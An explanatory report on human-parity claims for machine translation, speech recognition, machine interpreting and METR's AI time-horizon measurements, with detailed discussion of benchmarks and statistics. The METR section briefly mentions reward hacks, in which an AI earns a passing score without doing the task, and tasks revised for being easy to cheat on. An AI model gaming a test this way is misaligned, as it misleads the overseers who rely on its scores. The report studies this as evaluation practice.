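The 2026 evaluation improved the rating method but had fewer human translations to compare the machines with. WMT (2026) planned to have people rate every system except obvious outliers, and to show raters competing translations side by side, which makes differences easier to see. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 48 systems in the released ratings and 561,481 marked errors, about half of them major. But ten language pairs had no human reference translation. In the instructions for its companion task on automatic scoring, WMT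 (2026) warned that any references would be machine translations corrected by people or selected by software.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes how an AI judge ranked translations that people wrote from scratch against machine translations in seven language pairs. The human translations had an average rank of 13.3. Machine translations that people had corrected appeared in six pairs and had an average rank of 1.3. One possible explanation is that correcting a good machine translation now gives a better result than translating from scratch. The other is that the AI judge gives higher scores to translations that stay close to the structure of the source, as machine output tends to, and lower scores to people who translate more freely. Human ratings are needed to tell these explanations apart. A benchmark that compared AI judges with people gave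 some support to the second.

### The Last Translation Benchmark

A system with a high average score can still fail seriously on some passages. WMT found in 2025 that at least one system produced a near-perfect translation of most passages, yet even the best single system often scored below 90. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built the Last Translation Benchmark to collect such failures. Its first version contains 3,456 examples in 109 languages, all accepted before September 1, 2026. About 95% are written texts, 20 words long on average, and the rest use images, audio or video.

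Each example comes with one or more rules for judging its translation. In one example, the sentence to be translated into Czech is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, implies a woman, but these nurses must be men, so the rule forbids *sestra* and similar words. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol all broke this rule.

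A contributor submits the source text, a correct translation and the rules. The platform runs the text through up to ten translation systems, and an AI verifier checks every version against the rules. A translation must satisfy every rule to pass. The example qualifies only if the contributor's translation passes and all but two of the ten systems fail. Another contributor who is fluent in both languages then checks that the failures are serious and that an expert translator could pass.

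The rules make the verifier's job much easier than the translator's. A model that fails to detect that the nurses are men will probably also miss the error in someone else's translation, but it can check the gender if given a rule to do so.

Zouhar and colleagues tested 29 machine systems on 911 of the written examples, which they selected for difficulty and balanced across languages. The table shows some of the results. The first column gives the percentage of translations that passed every rule, as checked by Google's open-weight model Gemma 4. The other columns give quality scores out of 100. Human raters scored only some of the systems, on a smaller sample.

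| Translator | Passed all rules | Gemma 4's score, without rules | Human raters, without rules | Human raters, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human contributors | 99.1% | 78.3 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.7% | 83.4 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 87.3 | – | – |
| Google Translate | 2.9% | 61.8 | 39.4 | 27.7 |
| Lara | 2.3% | 71.0 | – | – |

Lara is presumably Translated's model. Its result would not contradict Translated's claims about ordinary commercial text, because these examples are far from ordinary.

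Without the rules, Gemma 4 rated both leading machines' translations above the human ones, while the human raters favored the human translations. This disagreement is a good reason to distrust an AI judge that ranks human work in the middle, as FACET did.

Most of the failures occurred because the models didn't notice the problem. When Zouhar and colleagues gave a group of language models only the text to translate, the models passed an average of 7.3% of the examples. Asking them to write their own rules first raised this to 13.0%. When given the contributors' rules, they passed 89.8%. The models could therefore usually write an acceptable translation once someone had pointed out the problem. However, some rules nearly give the answer. One is that *babka* means a pastry in the text, so a pass may show only that the model can follow an instruction. Noticing such problems unprompted is a large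 part of a translator's skill, and the models mostly failed to do so on these examples.

The gap between 43.7% and 99.1% is partly a product of how Zouhar and colleagues built the benchmark. At least eight of ten machines had to fail each example, so those ten could not average more than 20% at the time of submission. Systems that contributors never saw also did poorly. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 21.0% and the Chinese model Kimi K3 passed 18.0%, so the examples are hard for more than the original ten. But language models learn from similar data and probably share many weaknesses. The human score is even less surprising, because the same person wrote the rules and the human translation, and the platform rejected any example whose human translation failed.

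To check whether the human translations were better, Zouhar and colleagues asked 22 bilingual people to rate a sample of 317 examples in 19 language pairs. Before seeing the rules, the raters scored the human translations slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, at 81.4 against 77.0. After seeing them, they scored the human translations 90.8 and Gemini's 68.1. Seeing the rules may have helped raters notice real errors they had missed, as could easily happen with the Czech nurses. It may also have led them to care about a detail that had seemed minor, and Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge that raters and contributors may have judged importance differently. The smaller gap better estimates what a bilingual reader would notice unaided, though such a reader may miss an error that matters.

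WMT is closer to an average-case test, which estimates a system's translation quality across a broad range of texts, although its organizers now favour difficult ones. The Last Translation Benchmark is a worst-case test. It shows that certain failures exist and what causes them, but not how often they occur in ordinary work. A publisher budgeting for editors needs average-case evidence, while a hospital translating instructions for patients also needs worst-case evidence. Suppose a machine makes a serious error in one sentence in 200. Its average score would be excellent, and raters who saw a few dozen sentences would probably find nothing wrong. But if the errors occur independently, a 100-sentence document has about a 39% chance of containing at least one.

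## Controlled comparisons: spoken language

Some press reports wrongly said that Translated had measured how accurately machines translate speech. To translate speech as well as a person, a machine would have to recognise the words, translate them, say the result aloud and keep up with the speaker. By 2026 the best products could convey the meaning of a prepared English speech as well as good interpreters could, when the speech was read in a standard accent and translated into Chinese text. They did much worse on a spontaneous interview, and in a separate test of spoken output the best system lost most of the speaker's tone. There is little or no evidence of parity for strong accents, noisy rooms and less common languages.

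### Errors that pass down the chain

Most commercial systems work as a chain. Speech recognition software turns the audio into text, a translation model translates the text, and a synthesiser may then read the translation aloud. Suppose the first step gets 90 sentences in 100 right, the second correctly translates 90% of those, and the third voices 95% of the correct translations clearly. Only about 77 of the 100 sentences come out right, although each step succeeds at least 90% of the time.

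A direct system learns to translate straight from the audio. This avoids errors passed on from a transcript, but the system can still confuse one sound with another, and recordings paired with translations are scarcer than translated texts. In this example, it would need to get more than 77 sentences right to beat the chain.

The calculation assumes that no later step repairs an earlier mistake, though people often do this. Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, gives an example from a speech in which Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, spoke of "raw computing power". One product transcribed this as "rule computing power", and its Chinese translation referred to computing power with rules. An interpreter who missed the word "raw" could have said just "computing power".

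### Counting wrong words

Researchers usually score speech recognition by word error rate (WER). They line up the machine's transcript with a correct one and count the substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). They then divide the total by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says "I don't think we should raise the price in March", which is ten words. A machine transcribes this as "I think we should erase the the price in March". It has deleted "don't", substituted "erase" for "raise" and inserted an extra "the", so its word error rate (WER) is 3/10, or 30%. Each mistake counts as one error, even though the extra "the" is harmless and the missing "don't" reverses the speaker's advice.

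The error rate also depends heavily on the recording and the system's set-up. In *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026), two submissions from the same team had error rates of 6.4% and 26.9% on long English recordings.

### Microsoft's parity claim and IBM's second measurement

In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Microsoft researchers Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) claimed human parity in recognising telephone conversations. They used two standard sets of recordings. Switchboard contains pairs of strangers discussing an assigned topic, and CallHome contains friends and relatives talking about whatever they like.

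Researchers had long cited a human error rate of 4% for such speech, but the number came from a "personal communication" that nobody could trace. Xiong and colleagues therefore measured the rate themselves, to find out how accurate professionals are in their ordinary work. Microsoft already sent audio to a transcription company every week, and one week the researchers included the test recordings without mentioning it. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the transcript.

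IBM repeated the human measurement with more care. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, hired three transcribers chosen for their past work, and a senior colleague checked the results. The first pass alone took 12 to 14 times as long as the recordings. The two groups' error rates were as follows:

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
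|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's least accurate transcriber, before checking | 6.1% | 8.7% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

On Switchboard, the machines fell within the range of the human results, so whether they beat humans depended on which transcriber they were compared with. Microsoft's margin of 0.1 points came to about 21 words in a test of 21,400. The machines also had an advantage because 36 of the 40 speakers in the test appeared in their training data. On CallHome, even IBM's least accurate transcriber, whose transcript was unchecked, was clearly more accurate than both machines.

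IBM's baseline may overstate human accuracy as much as Microsoft's understated it. *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) points out that IBM's transcribers knew about the experiment and that IBM used the lowest error rate among them. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites a study of similar recordings in which very careful transcribers had error rates of 4.1% to 4.5% and quick ones 9.6%. About 95% of the disagreements between careful transcribers were judgment calls, such as those over contractions, hesitations or rapid speech. If a machine's error rate is below about 4%, its "errors" may therefore be words that careful people would also dispute.

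Microsoft's system matched professionals doing routine work. IBM's result shows that people who took more time did better, especially on casual speech. Both groups are legitimate baselines, but they support different claims, and readers can't tell from the term "human parity" which one a researcher used.

### Keeping up with the speaker

A simultaneous interpreter translates while the speaker is still talking. The delay between hearing something and saying it in the other language is called the ear-voice span. Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Interpreting*, cite averages of 2 to 5 seconds for human interpreters.

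Waiting longer usually makes a translation more accurate. The German sentence "Der Ausschuss hat den Vorschlag nach langer Debatte abgelehnt" means "The committee rejected the proposal after a long debate", but the listener doesn't hear "abgelehnt" ("rejected") until the end. A translator who starts early has to guess the outcome or choose an opening that fits either one, such as "The proposal came before the committee, and after a long debate...". Interpreters use many such techniques, and may also replace a list such as "spin dryer, cooker, and vacuum cleaner" with "electrical appliances" to save time. But an interpreter who waits too long may forget what the speaker said or have to rush to catch up. A machine doesn't have this memory problem, but waiting still delays the translation for its audience.

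Researchers measure a machine's delay in much the same way. *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (2026) uses a score called StreamLAAL, which averages how far the output lags behind an ideal translator that keeps pace with the speaker. A second version adds computing time, the only part of the delay that faster chips can reduce. If a system waits for 2 seconds of further speech before translating a word and then computes for 0.7 seconds, the delay is 2 seconds under the first version and 2.7 under the second.

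Machine interpreters have probably come closest to the human standard on delay. ByteDance advertised a delay of 3 seconds for its 2025 interpreting model, and Sperber and colleagues consider low delay largely achieved. A short delay proves little by itself, because a system can always translate sooner by guessing more. Showing parity with human interpreters would require measuring accuracy and delay in the same run.

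The main contests measure both, but they mostly compare machines with other machines. IWSLT (2026), the yearly International Conference on Spoken Language Translation, sets shared tasks that any team can enter. *Findings of the IWSLT 2025 Evaluation Campaign* (2025) reports that 32 teams took part in the previous year's tasks, which ranged from simultaneous translation to dubbing. IWSLT's *Offline ST track* (2026), which has no time limit, has become harder as the organizers have added new languages, subjects and speaking styles. As with WMT, this makes scores from different years hard to compare. The StreamLAAL study above used automatic scores to compare eight IWSLT systems with live translation services from Google, OpenAI and the start-up Gradium. Such comparisons can rank the machines, but they don't show whether any of them is as good as an interpreter.

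### Machines against interpreters

Two recent experiments put commercial products and interpreters to work on the same speeches. The first took place in June 2025 at the University of Warsaw, where Korybski, Figiel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair*, staged a live event with a Polish introduction, a 40-minute lecture in English and a question session. Two interpreters accredited by the European Union, two final-year students and two commercial services all worked at once. Evaluators then counted errors in samples totalling 2,073 words:

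| | Errors | Errors per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited interpreters | 11 | 5 |
| Students | 27 | 13 |
| Service 1 | 53 | 26 |
| Service 2 | 51 | 25 |

One service switched from "she" to "he" mid-sentence in a story about a Japanese woman who kills herself after losing her child. The other read a full stop aloud as "Dot". Each human result is based on only two people, and the evaluators apparently knew which transcripts came from machines. But a fivefold difference is too large for either problem to explain.

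Ding's February 2026 study had a much larger human group, with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students. It compared them with five products: Tencent Meeting, Microsoft Teams, Youdao, iFlyrec and Doubao. The people and the products all translated two recordings from English into Chinese, a prepared speech by Sunak and an interview with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Two experienced interpreters, one of them Ding, marked the errors. Major errors, which distorted or lost a key message, counted as 1, and minor errors counted as 0.2.

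The table gives each product's score on the two halves of each recording, followed by the number of interpreters, out of 26, that it beat. Ding labelled the products with letters to avoid ranking them by name.

| | Speech, first half | Speech, second half | Interview, first half | Interview, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System B | 7.0 (22) | 7.0 (21) | 14.4 (3) | 17.4 (6) |
| System E | 8.8 (19) | 10.8 (16) | 15.6 (2) | 14.4 (10) |
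| System C | 10.4 (18) | 15.8 (9) | 15.0 (2) | 18.2 (4) |
| System D | 26.2 (0) | 28.0 (0) | 20.8 (0) | 23.4 (0) |
| System A | 29.8 (0) | 34.8 (0) | 20.8 (0) | 22.4 (0) |

System B's result on the speech is the best evidence that part of the milestone has been met. The result held up when Ding changed the weight of major errors, and when she compared the machine only with interpreters who had no live transcript. But two of the five products did worse than every interpreter on both recordings.

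Ding scored the final text on the screen and did not measure delay. Captions can change after they first appear, so the machines may have benefited from corrections that an interpreter could make only aloud. The interpreters also had no chance to prepare, which they often have before a real conference.

The drop on the interview fits the Warsaw result, since the lecturer there was also speaking without a script. It doesn't prove that spontaneity was the cause, because Ding used only one recording of each kind, and the interview was also faster and had two speakers. If spontaneous speech is the difficulty, it affects much of the profession's work, since 13 of the 14 professionals said their usual assignments were at least as likely to be unscripted as scripted.

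Machines and people with similar scores made different mistakes. On the first half of the interview, the three best machines averaged 11 major errors of meaning each and almost no major omissions. The four interpreters with the closest scores averaged about six of each. An interpreter under pressure leaves things out, so the listener learns less than the speaker said, while a machine more often states something false in fluent Chinese. Ding did not test what listeners understood, but a false statement seems more dangerous than an omission when a decision depends on the interpretation.

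The source of System B's errors also changed. Speech recognition caused four of its five major errors in the second half of the prepared speech, so a better recogniser would have removed most of them. In the first half of the interview, speech recognition caused only 18% of the system's major errors. When Amodei said of improving AI that "that march has just been constant", four of the five products translated "march" as the month.

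### Accents, noise, overlapping voices and less common languages

Ding's recordings were easy for machines because both speakers had standard native accents, the sound went straight from one program to another, and neither talk was full of technical terms. The result may not hold for a panel of non-native speakers in an echoing hall. Accents cause trouble for people too. *What do the metrics mean?* (Downie and Moorkens, 2026) cites a study in which speakers' non-native accents led interpreters to leave things out. A fair test would therefore give people and machines the same accented speech.

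Downie and Moorkens also review tests of translation apps in medicine. In a 2023 test, the apps fell short of human interpreters even with little background noise and clearly separated sentences. In a 2024 test, they worked better for European languages than for others, and best when patients and doctors spoke plainly in full sentences. The medical staff thought them suitable only for factual exchanges with little emotional or cultural content. Today's apps are probably better, but a real clinic may have none of the near-ideal conditions in these tests.

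When several people talk, software also has to work out who said what. None of the five products in Ding's test marked a change of speaker. When Amodei thanked the interviewer "for having me" and she replied "Not at all", System B merged the two remarks into thanks for *not* making him attend in person. This happened while the speakers were taking turns, and overlapping speech would make the problem harder. Microsoft's 2016 test avoided much of the problem by giving the system audio from one side of the call at a time.

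Less common languages add further difficulties. IWSLT's *Low resource* track includes Quechua, an Andean language whose words have about three meaningful parts on average, compared with one and a half in English. Each root can therefore take many forms, and a small collection of training recordings will contain few of them. Written translation is already poor for some languages, as WMT's results for Maasai showed, and a chained speech translator would add recognition errors.

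### Tone of voice

"Did you see her?" can be sympathetic, eager or accusing, depending on the speaker's tone. A transcript doesn't record that tone, so a synthesiser reading out the translation has to generate one without it.

Ward, de Korte and colleagues (2026), in *The Interspeech 2026 Challenge on Transfer of Pragmatic Intent in Speech-to-Speech Translation*, tested how well translation preserves a speaker's tone, feeling and intent. Bilingual friends recorded unscripted conversations and then re-enacted selected lines in the other language, repeating each until both speakers were satisfied that the tone matched. Four bilingual raters compared 59 of the Spanish lines with their English re-enactments and with two machine translations of each. They scored only tone, feeling and intent, from 1 to 5, and ignored the literal meaning.

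The human versions averaged 4.59, the best machine 3.46 and Meta's open-source Seamless 2.98. Ward and colleagues then listened to a sample themselves and counted 107 shades of intent in the originals, such as amusement, hesitation or praise. The best machine conveyed 30 of them. Its output mostly sounded like someone reading aloud in a neutral tone.

The best machine was a chained system from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. Its designers gave the synthesiser the original Spanish recording as well as the translated text, so tone could bypass the transcript. This makes it seem less likely that chained systems must lose tone.

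The human standard was unusually high. The people in the recordings knew what they had meant and could try as often as they liked, while an interpreter gets one attempt at a stranger's words. Two of the raters had also helped make the recordings. A live interpreter would probably score below 4.59, so the gap between machines and working professionals may be smaller than 1.1 points. Large companies did not enter, and their products might do better.

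### What automatic scores miss

Sperber and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which machines beat interpreters on common translation metrics, but they contrast such results with users' continuing preference for human help. Much of the conflict arises because interpreters adapt what speakers say. An interpreter who turns a rambling sentence into a short, clear one may serve the audience well, but a metric that compares the output with a full written translation can count the missing words as errors. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *EviSI* that BLEU and COMET, two widely used metrics, may not consistently distinguish faithful adaptation from mistakes.

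Downie and Moorkens object more broadly that a close match to the source or to a reference translation does not show whether the interpreting served its purpose on that occasion. They cite two studies of church interpreters who added linking words that the preacher had not said. One study described the additions as a help to understanding, and the other counted them as errors. Downie and Moorkens conclude that automatic metrics can compare machines with each other but cannot, on their own, show that any interpreting was good enough.

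This is a persuasive argument against a single number for interpreting quality, but it doesn't rule out testing whether machines match human interpreters for a particular use. For example, researchers could check whether patients remember a doctor's instructions equally well after hearing a human interpreter or a machine. The result would matter to a hospital even if it didn't apply to conferences.

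Newer metrics are designed to match human judgment more closely. *Speech-to-speech assessment vs text-based assessment* (2025) combined audio and text measures but accounted for only about 47% of the variation in human scores. Yan and colleagues built an AI judge around criteria developed with professional interpreters, and it ranked English-to-Chinese systems in the same order as human raters did. They had no human ratings for five other language directions, so they could only show there that the judge tended to agree with COMET, one of the metrics they had set out to improve on.

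### Listening instead of reading

Human ratings have a similar weakness if people judge spoken translation by reading it. Ul Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025), in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, tested whether people score translations differently when they hear them instead of reading them. They used nine machine translations and one human translation of German texts from WMT's 2022 evaluation. One group of online workers read the English translations, and another heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. Both groups scored the translations from 0 to 100 by comparing them with a written reference translation.

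The systems ranked somewhat differently when people listened instead of reading. The online service Online-W came first among readers and fourth among listeners, while PROMT rose from third to first. Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that listening is substantially better at revealing differences between systems, but their significance tests only weakly support this. Of the 45 pairs of systems, 21 differed significantly when people read and 23 when they listened. The listeners also supplied about 14% more ratings, which by itself makes small differences easier to detect.

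The human translation came last in both conditions. The workers did not need to know German, so they could judge it only by how closely it matched the reference, and a good translator may word a sentence differently. Playing the translation aloud did not correct that bias.

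## Timed task suites: how long a task AI can finish

Tests of translation and interpreting each cover one skill, and their scores have no common unit. A word error rate of 5.8% on telephone calls cannot be compared with a quality score of 96.8 on Estonian fiction to determine which machine is closer to human ability. The evaluation group METR puts different tasks on one scale by timing how long skilled people take to complete them. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that METR estimates the system has a given chance of completing, usually 50%.

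METR's Joel Becker defended this choice of unit in a talk summarised by AI Engineer. A model that scores 50% on an ordinary benchmark may be halfway between guessing and expert work, but the score is little guide to what it can do. Benchmarks also saturate quickly. Most people know roughly how much work fits in an hour or a week, and a scale of hours has no maximum, although someone still has to build the longer tasks.

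### From stopwatch to curve

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and until November 2026 the longest took a person less than 30 hours. A typical task is to write a function or train a program to classify data. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result as a pass or fail.

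According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first times professionals with about five years' experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI and asks them to finish as fast as they can. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

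*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a typical task has about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

The AI then makes six separate attempts at each task. It works inside a program that lets it run commands and see the results, with limits on time and on how much text it can process. Reviewers check for "reward hacks", in which the AI gets a passing score without doing the task.

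Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the AI's 50% horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression inside the exponential is zero and the chance of success is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of task length changes that expression by the same amount, whether from one hour to two or from eight to sixteen.

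Suppose an AI has a horizon of 16 hours and b is 0.6. The formula gives these chances of success:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% |
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 4 hours | 77% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 35% |

At the 80% horizon, P is 0.8, so b (log₂ h − log₂ t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by b, which is 0.6, gives 2.31 doublings, or a factor of about 5, so the 80% horizon is 3.2 hours. An employer who needs four successes in five would care more about this figure than about the 16-hour horizon.

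But the 80% horizon is calculated from the fitted curve rather than measured separately. Thomas Kwa of METR explained in a January 2026 note on the method's limits that two numbers, h and b, determine the whole curve, so better results on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. If the AI in the example starts to solve a few more of the longest tasks, h might rise to 20 hours while the curve flattens to b = 0.4. Its 80% horizon would then fall from 3.2 hours to 1.8, even if it got no worse at short tasks.

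Horizons at higher reliability are even harder to estimate. The formula gives a 99% horizon of just under five minutes in the original example, but this figure is nearly meaningless. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect AI would score only 98%.

### What a 16-hour horizon does not mean

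The horizon measures how long people take to do a task, not how long an AI works alone or how fast it runs. METR's AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A long list of short tasks doesn't count as a long task. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR wants tasks that are harder to split, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault.

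A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, some of which an AI reliably completes and others it reliably fails. One GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, a system's repeated attempts at a task all passed or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts had been independent. Running the AI again therefore often doesn't help, and a user who knows which tasks it can do will succeed much more than half the time.

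A manager can't simply hand over every task below the horizon. Suppose an AI attempts a 16-hour task with a 50% chance of success, and an employee spends two hours checking the result. If the result is wrong, the employee discards it and does the whole job. On average, the employee spends 2 hours plus half of 16, or 10 hours, so the AI saves six hours. If checking takes eight hours, the AI saves no time. For the same reason, Kwa warns that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can automate.

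Headlines rarely mention these conditions. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a result about self-contained tasks with checkable answers, but an employee's week also involves meetings, half-explained requests and knowledge of what the team tried last year.

### From two seconds to sixteen hours

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Kwa, West and colleagues estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little more than tripled each year. The horizon was two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and about 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. OpenAI's o3 soon raised the record to nearly two hours.

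In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, usually because a task was confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on. It also estimated the trend again:

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
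| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The first row uses the old estimates for models from before 2023 in both columns.)

On both task suites, the horizon doubled faster among recent models. Changing the tasks made growth since 2023 look about 20% faster, even though the models were the same. It raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered that of one GPT-4 version from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. A model's measured horizon therefore depends heavily on which tasks METR chose.

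The suite had few tasks hard enough for the newest models. It contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. Claude Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. A later review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of around 12 hours.

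The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra expected the suite to run out of tasks hard enough to measure AI agents. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (March 2026), Cotra pointed to agents that had written a web browser or a C compiler, work that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year, and doubted that METR could build enough new software tasks to measure them. A month later, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete.

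On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If an AI passes most of the 16-hour tasks, its success curve crosses 50% at some longer task length, where there is little data. Whether the estimate is 20 hours or 60 then depends on a few results and on the assumption that the curve keeps its shape.

### Longer tasks and tasks of judgment

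METR responded to this problem with a new suite on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) examined public models on abilities that matter for AI research and development. They added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended tasks.

Faisal reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. If the original seven-month trend had continued from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes, the horizon would have been about seven hours by November 2026. The January figures already showed the faster pace. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between the January figures for models since 2023 and since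 2024. The November figure therefore confirms that rapid growth continued, but doesn't show that it sped up again during 2026.

The longer tasks are harder to time, so most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Timing several skilled people for a week on each of many tasks would be slow and expensive. When a task is listed as taking a working week, that length is therefore often someone's judgment rather than a measured time.

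The open-ended tasks address a different weakness. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from a score. This works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but poorly when success is hard to define or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two METR tests that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs for usefulness in their own work. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments, a task people had also done.

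METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models had improved at the design task, where METR rated the best ones from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". Since the staff still found none of the designs useful, the bar was presumably lower than what METR's researchers would need before adopting one.

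The evaluation-design test is closer to AI research than most automatically scored tasks, because a laboratory needs good evaluations to tell whether its new ideas work. But it doesn't by itself show that models are worse than people at designing evaluations, because METR's staff might also reject most designs from competent outside researchers. A fair comparison would mix human and AI designs and hide who made them. The philosophy test includes a human comparison, but skill at scoring philosophical arguments may have little to do with choosing a good experiment.

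Nobody can yet calculate a doubling time for AI judgment, because METR has few tasks that test it and a change in rating from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be measured in hours. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that the models fell short on them.

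### How much the statistics matter

The logistic curve rests on the assumption that difficulty rises by the same amount with each doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI based on which systems passed it, then fitted a flexible curve to show how difficulty changes with human time.

The relation was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for an AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

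To check that the bend was not just a quirk of the sample, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted their curves to four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. Their curves did better than METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly those of the GPT-4 era. The old and new curves nearly coincided for the strongest systems, so the finding changes the account of progress in 2023 and 2024 more than it changes the latest horizons.

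Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system without converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, so METR's chart seems to be a good record of ability at these tasks, even where its figures in minutes are inaccurate. The new suite includes tasks much longer than a day, where there could be another flat stretch or a steep one.

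Another objection is that the method itself produces the trend. *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 post by the LessWrong user shash42, argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the line. METR also tends to add models that it expects to advance the record. The objection is partly right, because under METR's formula an ability score that rises by the same amount every month is equivalent to a horizon that doubles at regular intervals.

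But the formula can't make the ability score rise steadily. METR does not use release dates when it fits the curves, so a year without better models would appear as a flat stretch on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, which they call entirely empirical.

A constant doubling time, however short, is compatible with steady progress in the underlying ability. If AI were accelerating its own development, as in a singularity, the doubling time should shrink, and it has shrunk since 2019. But reinforcement learning on checkable tasks could also have shortened it, since METR has mostly tested models on such tasks, and the time horizon is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

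The human times contain errors of their own. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for failed attempts, small numbers of testers and tasks that no tester had completed. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%. The horizons were less secure:

- Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because a person who gives up after three hours shows that the task may take longer than three hours.
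- A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 16-hour horizon could become 7 hours or 37.

Such errors leave the trend unchanged because they affect all the horizons together. If the true human times were all 2.3 times longer, horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours would become 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, and would still double just as often.

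Errors that grow with task length are more serious. Suppose the horizon seems to rise from 1 hour to 16 in sixteen months, which is four doublings, or one every four months. If people could really do the "16-hour" tasks in 8 hours, there were only three doublings, or one every 5.3 months. Over the whole record, from 2 seconds to 16 hours, the same mistake would remove only one of nearly fifteen doublings, so the long-run trend is much better established than the recent acceleration.

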